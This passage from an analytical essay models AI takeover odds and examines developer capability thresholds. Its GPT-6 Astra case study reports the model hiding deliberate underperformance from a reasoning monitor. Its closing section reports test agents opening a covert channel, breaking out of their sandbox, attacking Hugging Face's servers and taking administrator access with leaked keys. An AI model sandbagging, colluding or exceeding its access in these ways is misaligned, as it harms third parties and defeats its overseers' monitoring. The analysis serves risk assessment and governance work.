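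The chance of success rises unevenly with the strength of the attack. Against defences of 100, raising A from 10 to 20 adds about 3 percentage points, while raising it from 50 to 60 adds more than 6. The curve is steepest where A is about 58% of D and the chance is 25%. Early growth in skill or access can therefore look harmless for some time before the same amount of growth starts to raise the chance much more.

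### The skill needed for even odds

The odds are even when A equals D, that is, when skill × access = D. The skill threshold at even odds is therefore

c* = D/access

If defence could plausibly be anywhere from 100 to 300 and access anywhere from 1 to 10, c* ranges from 10 to 300. If a model's skill falls within that range, knowing its skill isn't enough to tell whether it could take over.

For other probabilities of success p, the threshold is D/access multiplied by √(p/(1 − p)). If defence is 100 and access is 1, an AI needs skill 33 for a 10% chance, 100 for an even chance and 300 for a 90% chance. Two people who agree on every input can therefore set thresholds that differ by a factor of nine, because one takes "capable" to mean "might succeed" and the other takes it to mean "would almost certainly succeed".

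The formula assumes the relative conception, since tripling D always triples c*, so the example isn't evidence for that conception. A defender of the absolute conception would probably object to treating access as a separate input, because a skilled AI can get more access for itself. Suppose access equals a tenth of skill. Then A is skill²/10, and c* is 32 when defence is 100 and 55 when it is 300, so tripling defence multiplies c* by only 1.7. The more steeply access rises with skill, the closer c* comes to a fixed level. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how much access an extra unit of skill brings, which self-replication tests such as RepliBench could help to measure.

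### Adding time

Skill again starts at 10, access at 1 and defence at 100. If skill doubles every four months and defence doubles every year, the attack gains a net two doublings a year on the defence. To reach even odds, the attack has to grow tenfold relative to the defence, which takes about 3.3 doublings, or about 1.7 years. By then defence has risen to about 320, and the threshold has risen with it.

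If access also doubles every year, the attack gains three doublings a year and reaches even odds after about 1.1 years, when the model's skill is only 100. Wider access has brought the date forward by about seven months and allowed a much less skilled model to reach even odds.

Defenders can delay the date by strengthening defences at the start or by improving them faster. Tripling defences at the start delays it by a little under ten months if access stays fixed. Doubling defences every six months instead of every year postpones even odds from 1.7 years to 3.3. If defences doubled as often as skill did, the chance would stay at 1% for as long as access didn't grow. A one-time increase in defences only delays the date by a fixed amount, so against an improving attacker, how fast defences improve matters more in the long run.

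An error in the starting values also changes the date when the odds become even. If the true ratio of attack to defence is twice the assessor's estimate, that date is six months earlier.

### A model of AI building AI

In 2026 EleutherAI, an AI research group, published a much more detailed model of a related contest. It concerns the AI labour that developers use to build later AI systems. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a summary for general readers, presents it as a race between two pools of labour. The main quantities are:

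- cooperative AI labour, which helps people oversee AI and tends to produce successors that do the same
- uncooperative AI labour, which tends to produce successors that are harder to oversee and correct
- human labour, which stays constant and so matters less as AI labour grows
- monitoring, the accumulated means of finding and fixing misbehaviour
- evasion, the accumulated obstacles to finding it, which come partly from deliberate hiding and partly from the growing complexity of AI systems

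Monitoring detects a share of uncooperative behaviour equal to monitoring/(monitoring + evasion), which is Tullock's formula with an exponent of 1. Developers then fix the behaviour they have found, but only at a limited rate.

Cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative labour by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Its central estimate is that 6.2% of cooperative work leaks. It assumes that both pools reproduce themselves equally well, and that a unit of uncooperative labour produces evasion twice as fast as a unit of cooperative labour produces monitoring. From published tests, it estimates that about 2.5% of current AI behaviour is visibly uncooperative. It guesses that monitoring finds half of the total, which would make the true share about 5%.

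With these values, the uncooperative share rises until it settles at about 25%. At that point, 75 of every 100 units of AI labour are cooperative, and they produce about 5 uncooperative units in the next generation. The 25 uncooperative units reproduce themselves, which brings the uncooperative total to 30. Developers find and fix about a fifth of those, leaving 24. They discard some of the work they intercept, so total output is 96 units and the uncooperative share stays at 25%.

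EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk, though it calls this line somewhat arbitrary. Tripling monitoring effort or fixing known problems about six times as fast would keep the share below 10%. But even extremely fast repairs could not push it below about 8%, because developers can fix only the problems they have found. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain values at random from wide ranges, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of the runs.

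The speed of AI progress makes no difference to these results. EleutherAI measures time by the growth of AI labour and assumes that monitoring, evasion and the turnover of AI systems all keep pace with that growth, so faster progress leads to the same events in fewer months. Speed does matter in the worked example, because defences there double once a year however fast skill grows. Which assumption is better depends on the defence. AI can write monitoring software quickly, but a power company may still need years to replace its equipment.

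The 25% figure is neither the chance of a takeover nor the share of society under AI control. The model also leaves out direct attacks by uncooperative AI on the cooperative pool, so it becomes less informative as the uncooperative share grows. EleutherAI acknowledges this limitation and that several inputs are weakly supported. For example, it has no strong reason to set the advantage of evasion at 2 instead of 10. The model also treats all misbehaviour as self-reproducing, although most of today's is not. If only a tenth is, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%. Sudden changes raise the share instead. When EleutherAI let leakage and reproduction fluctuate moderately over time, the proportion of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 25% and 29%.

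### A race between attackers and defenders

Two Federal Reserve researchers, writing in a personal capacity, built a model that is closer to the worked example. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, consider an attacker who uses AI agents against financial institutions. The attacker is a person or group and not an AI seeking control, but the equations would be the same for either:

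change in a = a × (μe^(−θP) − δ)

change in P = π − ξa

hazard = Λ₀ × a × e^(−θP)

The attacker's capability, a, grows at rate μ when nothing prevents it and decays at rate δ. Prevention, P, is the stock of measures that remove or harden dangerous options, and θ is the effectiveness of each unit. Defenders add prevention at rate π, while the attacker's growing capability opens up new options at rate ξ. The hazard is the rate at which irreversible harm occurs, and Λ₀ sets its scale.

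Either prevention accumulates faster than the attacker can open new options, and the hazard falls towards zero, or the attacker exhausts the stock of prevention and the hazard grows without limit. With Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative values, the two sides balance only when capability is exactly 0.6 and prevention is about 1.6. The hazard grows without limit if the attacker starts with a capability of 0.5 against no prevention, but falls towards zero if it starts with 0.7 against prevention of 3. The more capable attacker loses, so no single level of capability separates safe from dangerous in this model.

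Nagaraj and Lee also compare the cost of detecting attacks with the cost of deleting a dangerous option altogether. Detection has to keep up with a rising level of capability, so its total cost, with future spending discounted, is

cost of detection = K/(r − g)

where g is the growth rate of the attacker's capability, r is the discount rate and K is a constant. (This r is separate from the r that stands for an AI's resources.) In their example K is 0.5 and r is 10%. Detection then costs 5 if the attacker doesn't improve, 8 if capability grows by 3.75% per period, and 50 if it grows by 9%. Deleting the option costs 2 in every case. They warn against treating the two as substitutes, because detection limits reversible harm while deletion removes a source of irreversible harm.

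Deletion corresponds to setting access to zero along one route. An AI cannot use a payment system that doesn't exist, however skilled it is, so even a superintelligence could not overcome this defence directly. But deletion protects only that route, and it is available only for options that society can do without. Prevention that only hardens a target gives no such guarantee, because the hazard keeps rising with capability for any fixed value of P.

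Their low opinion of detection follows from an assumption, because the hazard equation leaves detection out. That assumption is reasonable for a payment that nobody can reverse. It is less reasonable for takeover, because people who detected an AI's early steps could still interrupt them.

### How such estimates go wrong

Multiplying skill by access implies that enough of one can always replace the other. This is sometimes true, as with Sotala's example of an ordinary person who commands a nuclear arsenal. But a chess program with skill 1 at everything relevant could not use access worth 100 if someone gave it that access, even though the formula would then give it an even chance of takeover.

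Averaging different skills causes a similar error. Suppose a takeover requires hacking, persuasion and industrial production, and an AI with access 1 has skill levels of 190, 5 and 105 respectively. The average is 100, which gives even odds against defences of 100. If the AI instead has to succeed at each stage separately against defences of 100, its chances are 78%, 0.25% and 52%, or about 0.1% for all three. The AI would be far more dangerous if it could get people to do the persuading for it, so the estimate depends on whether the weak skill is indispensable.

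Using a single number for defence can also hide the shared faults described earlier. Suppose an attack of strength 100 faces defences of 300, of which 200 comes from two AI security systems worth 100 each. Each system has a 20% chance of failing. Putting the defences' average strength of 260 into the formula gives the attacker a 13% chance of success. Averaging the attacker's chance over the possible failures instead gives 15% if the systems fail independently, and 18% if they run on the same model and always fail together. Nagaraj and Lee show that pooling the readings of many AI monitors removes only the errors they don't share. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the variance of the pooled error never falls below 30% of a single monitor's.

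An assessor can measure defences only along the routes someone has thought of. A model with skill 10 and access 1 has a 1% chance against defences of 100, but if an overlooked route has defences of only 20, its chance by that route is 20%. Past incidents are a poor guide to such routes. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the records mostly contain attacks by criminals seeking profit, while an attacker who wanted to bring down the whole system might cause no incidents before the main attack. They recommend reverse stress testing, in which the assessor assumes the system has failed and works backward to what could have caused it. This may uncover routes that a list of known attacks leaves out, though it can't show that none remain.

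The choice of exponent is harder to defend than any of the other inputs. Nothing about AI takeover suggests that it should be 2, and other values give very different results when access is 1 and defence is 100:

| Exponent | Chance at skill 10 | Skill needed for a 10% chance | Chance at skill 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 24% | 1.2 | 76% |
| 1 | 9% | 11 | 91% |
| 2 | 1% | 33 | 99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 48 | 99.9% |

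A low exponent makes weak systems look dangerous and strong ones look beatable. Someone could therefore choose 3 to reassure the public about a weak model, or 0.5 to alarm them. For ordinary warfare, records of many battles can help settle which exponent to use. Hirshleifer, for example, compared the shape of his curves with a study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, but there is no comparable record of AI takeover attempts.

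The formula might also need a different shape. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of the ratio:

p = 1/(1 + e^(k(D − A)))

With k at 0.02, the difference formula gives an attack of 100 against defences of 300 about a 2% chance of success, compared with 10% under the ratio formula. Hirshleifer thought the ratio suited open battlefields where both sides are fully informed, and the difference suited conflicts with places to hide and poor information. A takeover attempt seems closer to the second kind. But the difference formula also gives an attacker with no strength a 12% chance against defences of 100. Hirshleifer could justify a result like this because p can also stand for a share of the prize, and a nation that surrenders may keep some of its wealth. That justification fails when p is the probability of an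 AI takeover, because a system with no strength, such as a switched-off computer, should have no chance of success.

Both formulas, with any exponent, give even odds when attack and defence are equal, so the even-odds threshold is the result that depends least on the choice of formula. An assessor who needs the odds when the two sides are unequal should calculate them with several exponents and report the range. Someone must still judge when attack and defence are equally strong, and no existing test measures the two in the same units.

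## Setting and reading capability thresholds

Developers and lawmakers have to decide which models need extra protection before there is a common unit of attack and defence. Most of them use capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which a developer or a law requires added safeguards. The wording of actual thresholds mixes the absolute and relative conceptions, even though a threshold looks absolute because it sorts models by what they can do.

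None of the thresholds discussed here is a threshold for takeover. OpenAI's thresholds concern severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model could do that much harm without coming close to controlling humanity's future. But people cite these thresholds in arguments about takeover, so it helps to know what crossing one means.

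### How developers and the EU word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each field, OpenAI sets a High level for models that significantly increase an existing risk and a Critical level for models that create a risk with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing a model at either level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level.

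Several of these levels refer to a date. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical in self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains this for several months. The cyber levels refer instead to the target's defenses. One way to reach High involves "reasonably hardened" targets, and both ways to reach Critical involve "hardened" ones, meaning systems whose makers have added protections that make attacks difficult.

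Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold", with four entries:

- Non-novel weapons: the AI can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
- Novel weapons: with the AI, a well-resourced team could do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. "Otherwise" means in a world with no AI better than the best models of 2023.
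- Automated research: the AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.
- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: people rely heavily on the AI and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has moderate skill at autonomous action and subterfuge. It could therefore plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

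The entry on misaligned AI relates most closely to takeover. Anthropic expects it to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with its successors' training and with the evidence about their safety.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines several capability levels by the harm a model would add. A model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. For misalignment, the framework describes a model that understands its situation well enough and acts stealthily enough that, without extra monitoring, nobody could rule out that it would seriously undermine human control.

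In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The systemic risks it covers include loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories set their own risk tiers, which they must define in terms of model capabilities and may supplement with other measures, such as estimates of risk. But the code's list of risk sources includes the model's tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users, and the balance between offence and defence. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the code and a Californian law on frontier AI. In that framework, cyber risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which depends on how high the barriers already are.

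The laws also set thresholds based on the amount of computing used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's law covers models above 10^26. Changes in society cannot alter this amount once a model is finished, but it is only a rough guide to the model's ability.

| Threshold | Ability named | Targets, existing tools or added risk | Deployment or access |
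| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Helping novices make known threats | Compared with the tools of 2021 | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Automating attacks, or finding and exploiting flaws | "Reasonably hardened" targets; existing bottlenecks | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Creating new exploits or attacks without human guidance | "Hardened" targets | Assumes the model has tools |
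| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Superhuman research | Compared with progress in 2024 | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replacing a leading specialist | Compared with the models of 2023 | Assumes a well-resourced team |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replacing its research staff | Compared with earlier rates of progress | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI | Moderate autonomy and subterfuge | Higher odds of a later catastrophe | Heavy reliance and extensive access |
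| Google DeepMind, cyber | Helping with high-impact attacks | Additional expected harm | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, misalignment | Situational awareness and stealth | Undermining human control | Assumes no extra monitoring |
| EU code, loss of control | Left to the developer's tiers | Offence-defence balance, among the sources of risk | Tools, oversight and users, among the sources of risk |

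Changes in society affect the table's thresholds differently. A comparison with 2021 or 2023 uses society as it was in that year, so later improvements in vaccines or policing don't change which models qualify. "Hardened" has no date, so its meaning can shift as defences improve. Additional expected harm changes whenever the world becomes better or worse at absorbing an attack. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI is the only developer's threshold in the table that an unchanged model can cross only because people come to rely on it more.

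OpenAI also lists abilities that it studies without setting High or Critical levels for them. One is autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources. This is closer to takeover than anything in the three main fields, but OpenAI considers the threat models too immature to set a threshold.

OpenAI had a capability threshold for persuasion until 2025, when it removed it, partly because it thinks many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this unconvincing and quoted the old Critical level, which described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. He is right that OpenAI's explanation doesn't cover this extreme case. Public education might help people resist ordinary propaganda, but no one has shown that it would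 work against an AI that could persuade almost anyone.

### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical cyber level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company concluded that it had. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level. Meeting either of two conditions is enough:

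- Working without human help, the model can find and build zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems that people actually use. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.
- The model can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

The benchmark scores are the weakest part of the evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspects the score is too high because Astra had seen some old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI then built a test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on this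 test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The expert-led tests are more persuasive. OpenAI's staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 sub-agents. They supervised it but could not offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found, within 12 hours, a way to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account.

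The security company Irregular tested Astra separately. In one set of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

This evidence supports the zero-day condition better than the one about novel attacks. Even for the zero-day condition, OpenAI had to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" system must be. Its framework allows such judgments because its safety advisory group weighs all the available evidence instead of applying a single pass mark.

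Under the framework, once a model is Critical, OpenAI should halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a more limited response. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the early evidence about Astra and a July incident involving the company Hugging Face. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It also isolated its research machines more thoroughly and began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, which it estimated added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

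OpenAI judged the resulting safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. In tests with prompts designed to defeat safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

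In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026, two weeks before the designation, it still described the update as a future task. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* noted that much of the document dated from 2023. The threshold prompted action, but OpenAI had to work out much of it as it went.

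### Would Astra still qualify in a patched world?

If the world's software makers repaired only the flaws Astra had reported, and Astra stayed the same, Astra would almost certainly still be Critical, because it could look for other flaws.

In a more thorough effort, defenders might run Astra itself on every critical system, repair whatever it found, and repeat this until it found nothing. Astra would then fail the zero-day condition, although it would be no worse at finding flaws than before.

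Astra might not fail the condition for long. Suppose a browser contains 40 flaws that Astra could exploit, and the browser's developers add 10 more each year. One clean-up would remove the 40, but about five new ones would appear within six months. If the developers ran Astra on each new version before releasing it, the number could stay close to zero. So whether Astra met the condition would depend on the software industry's habits, even if the model stayed the same.

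A model might still meet the condition about novel attacks even if all software were perfectly patched, because an attacker can deceive an employee or use a stolen password without exploiting a software flaw. It is harder to say whether Astra would stay Critical under this condition, since OpenAI published less evidence about such attacks.

OpenAI's definition also leaves unclear whether "hardened" means protected by the standards of 2026 or by the standards of the day. On the first reading, Astra will always qualify, because anyone could retest it on the same software. On the second, it could lose the designation as standards rise. Irregular's results suggest that this ambiguity already matters, because the case for rating Astra Critical would be weaker if only fully hardened targets counted.

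Astra's Critical designation does not depend on the access it is given. OpenAI explains the level as what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", so a copy on a sealed server is just as Critical as one on the open internet. The designation therefore describes a general ability, in the sense used earlier, and using it as evidence about takeover also requires facts about Astra's actual access.

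### The case for setting thresholds on the model

A developer can test its model before deciding whether to release it. Society's resilience is difficult to measure even today, as the attempt to assess Australia's showed, and the developer has no way to test what it will be in two years. A threshold on the model lets the developer act on the information it has.

This advantage depends on the tests finding what the model can do. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out an ability. Deliberate underperformance is a worse problem. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases. The experiment doesn't show that Astra would hide its abilities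 unprompted, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried.

Fixed thresholds are also harder to explain away than general assurances. Before a test, a developer can write down the score that would worry it, and it will look bad if it later ignores that score. OpenAI's threshold for a set of virology questions is 31%, about the level of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 56%, so there is little room to dispute that it crossed the threshold.

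Other scores need more interpretation. Astra scored 63% on questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, below the mark of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of them. Counting each refusal as a correct answer raises the score to 90%. OpenAI took this cautious approach, which put Astra above the mark on three of the four High biology tests instead of two.

The third advantage is comparison between companies. An independent tester can give the same problems to every developer's model, but the developers' own thresholds are harder to compare. If AI tripled the speed of research, that could cross Anthropic's threshold, which requires a doubling, but fall short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. The companies also measure from different starting points.

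A single company's wording can be just as hard to interpret. In an earlier post on cyber resilience, OpenAI said its High level included working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", which sounds much like its Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level less than 17 months after publishing that version, so models can reach a threshold quickly even if it sounds remote.

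### Stale baselines and wider access

A fixed threshold can become too strict or too lenient as society changes. If every company that sells synthetic DNA began screening orders, a model that helped novices make biological weapons might do less harm, but it would still count as High compared with 2021. If hospitals and power companies came to depend on AI, a model just below the threshold might become more dangerous even if nothing new had been learned about the model.

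Updating the baseline every year would create a different problem. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by 4 percentage points more than its predecessor did, and the threshold is an increase of 10 points. If testers compare each model only with its predecessor, no model ever crosses the threshold, even after ten models have together raised the chance by 40 points. With a fixed baseline, the third model crosses it. This is a good reason for OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their 2021 and 2023 baselines, provided that someone also checks how society has changed since then.

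A model threshold is most likely to miss wider access. In the worked example, a threshold at skill 50 would not have been crossed when the model with skill 10 gained access. Something similar can happen, on a much smaller scale, whenever a company builds a new product on an old model. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to Astra's system card. Such an agent has more opportunities to act than an equally skilled model that waits for questions.

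OpenAI's framework partly deals with this. A significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights or adding major features, can require a new assessment. But the rule applies to new or updated deployments, so thousands of customers gradually giving their agents more authority might not trigger it.

Safeguards depend on access more than the thresholds do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes containment during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after public release. OpenAI also accepts that a misaligned model may be considered safe if restricted permissions leave it no means of carrying out the harm in question. So a company can classify a model by c and then manage it largely by limiting r.

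### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe a more direct alternative: risk thresholds, which define how much risk is too much. For instance, a company might set a limit, in percentage points, on how much its system may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

A capability threshold fixes c, while a risk threshold fixes the chance of harm and lets the permitted c vary with r and s. In the formula from the worked example, if the highest acceptable chance of takeover is 1%, the permitted skill is about 10 when access is 1 and defences are 100. It falls to 1 if access rises to 10, and rises to 30 if access stays at 1 and defences triple.

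Koessler and his co-authors consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because risk is what people ultimately care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. This seems right for takeover, because its estimated probability can change tenfold depending on the formula used.

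Later policies combine capability and risk in different ways. The EU code requires capability tiers and makes risk estimates optional. OpenAI uses capability to decide when it needs safeguards, then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. Astra's Critical rating is therefore consistent with OpenAI's judgement that it was safe enough to release, because that judgement was about the risk remaining after safeguards.

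Anthropic has moved further towards judging risk. In the current version of its policy, it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, whereas earlier versions relied on predefined safety levels. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a threshold has been passed. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments.

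That need is more pressing for risk thresholds than for capability thresholds. A developer arguing about risk can base its case on its safeguards, its customers and the state of the world as well as on test scores, and it knows more about most of these than its critics do. Anthropic currently requires a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, can also request a review.

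### When another developer is less careful

Some policies also make a developer's obligations depend partly on what its rivals do. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

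This clause is relative even where the capability threshold is not. When OpenAI uses it, the required response to a model changes because another dangerous model now exists, but the model's classification stays the same.

Anthropic's earlier policy aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic dropped this aim because it feared that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would determine the pace of development. Its current policy allows marginal risk analysis, which means arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the risks other AI systems already pose. If that argument plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, meaning the total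 risk, including what would exist anyway. This use of "absolute" is unrelated to the absolute conception of takeover capability.

Marginal reasoning works best for misuse. If a criminal can already get the same help from a rival's model, a refusal from OpenAI's model prevents little harm. Marginal reasoning works less well for AI takeover, because each misaligned model adds risk even when others already exist. Suppose five developers each run a system with an independent 2% chance per year of causing a disaster. Each developer can say its own share is small, but the chance of at least one disaster is almost 10% a year. If the systems might also cooperate, the chance could be higher.

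OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits a race to lower standards but does not prevent one, because a company could keep the promise by being only slightly more protective than the worst developer in the industry.

### A model threshold with its assumptions attached

A workable compromise is to keep the threshold on the model but treat it as a proxy for danger in a particular society. The developer would write down the facts about society that make the threshold a sensible one, and would set a date for checking them. An entry might read as follows:

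- Threshold: the model completes a specified cyberattack test in at least half of its attempts.
- Assumptions: operators of critical systems install urgent security updates within two weeks, power companies can run their grids without AI, and no customer lets the model control industrial equipment without supervision.
- Review: in six months, or as soon as any of the assumptions fails.

The numbers are invented, but a person could check each assumption. The developer would still have a score to test before release, and a critic could dispute the assumptions without disputing the score.

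None of the developers' thresholds examined here is fully set out in this way, though several are in part. OpenAI dates some of its baselines and reopens its assessment when deployment changes significantly. But it reviews the fields it tracks "periodically", without naming a date, and doesn't state in its cyber thresholds how quickly it assumes defenders will repair flaws. Google DeepMind compares some models with reference scenarios, which could include assumptions about defences, but it doesn't state those assumptions in the thresholds themselves.

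Anthropic comes closer, because it names reliance and access in its threshold for misaligned AI. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, including any that haven't changed. But it doesn't state what vaccines, screening or policing it assumes in its weapons thresholds. Signatories of the EU code commit to reassessing their frameworks at least every twelve months and to updating their report on a model if its use has changed materially. The code lets them decide which facts about society their tiers depend on.

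Written assumptions would also give a developer one more thing to adjust, since a company that wanted to release a model could announce that defences had improved and raise the threshold. Developers already revise their policies often. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, and its policy went through five versions between February and July. To limit the temptation, a policy could lower the threshold at once if an assumption failed, but let the developer raise it only after someone outside the company had confirmed that society was better defended.

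## Reading warning signs

Between threshold reviews, people have to judge the danger from whatever they happen to notice, such as a surprising test score or an agent that breaks out of its test environment. A warning sign is an observation that should raise one's estimate of the chance that a takeover is or will become possible. Where to look for warning signs depends on whether one uses an absolute or a relative conception of takeover capability.

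On the absolute conception, the warning signs are test results, such as those behind Astra's Critical rating, and failed takeover attempts by weaker systems, because both show how close AI ability has come to a roughly fixed threshold. On the relative conception, these signs still matter, but so do changes outside the model, such as wider permissions, defences that fall behind, and essential functions that can no longer run without AI.

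| Observation | Meaning on the absolute conception | Meaning on the relative conception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new model does better on attack tests | Ability is nearer the threshold | The same, if the test resembles real conditions |
| A weaker system tries and fails | Ability is below the threshold | Ability is below what those defences require |
| A company lets an old model spend money without approval | Almost nothing | The threshold has fallen |
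| A power company dismisses the staff who could run its grid by hand | Almost nothing | The threshold has fallen |
| Hospitals practise working without AI | Almost nothing | The threshold has risen |

An unchanged model can therefore become dangerous, or stop being dangerous, without any change in its test results. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes a similar, small-scale case inside OpenAI on 19 July 2026. Agents that had taken no part in an earlier break-in found keys that other agents had left in a shared store, and used them to gain administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters. Finding the keys gave them more access but no more skill. Repairs can make an unchanged model less dangerous, as in the earlier case of Astra facing thoroughly patched software.

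### The July attack on Hugging Face

The earlier break-in was the best-documented AI incident of 2026. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well two models could exploit software flaws, and it had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The three came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI reports that its agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

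Part of this was skill. The agents found flaws that nobody had reported, kept going for days and split the work among hundreds of them. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models are similar in scale, so size alone doesn't explain the research model's larger role. But we can't tell how much more likely agents running on the research model were to take part without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

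Access also played a large part. OpenAI had not given these agents an internet connection, but it had connected them all to one internal server that supplied software. The agents used that server to communicate with each other and to get out. Once outside, they used login details that people had left exposed on the public internet.

OpenAI's weakest defence was its response to alarms. Agents had been leaving one another notes on the server since May, and around 26 May an internal team saw some of this activity along with forbidden internet use. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server. It made repairs and resumed its cyber tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI admits in its report that some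 early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights this passage. OpenAI may have received a more general warning too. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that someone had told the company its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

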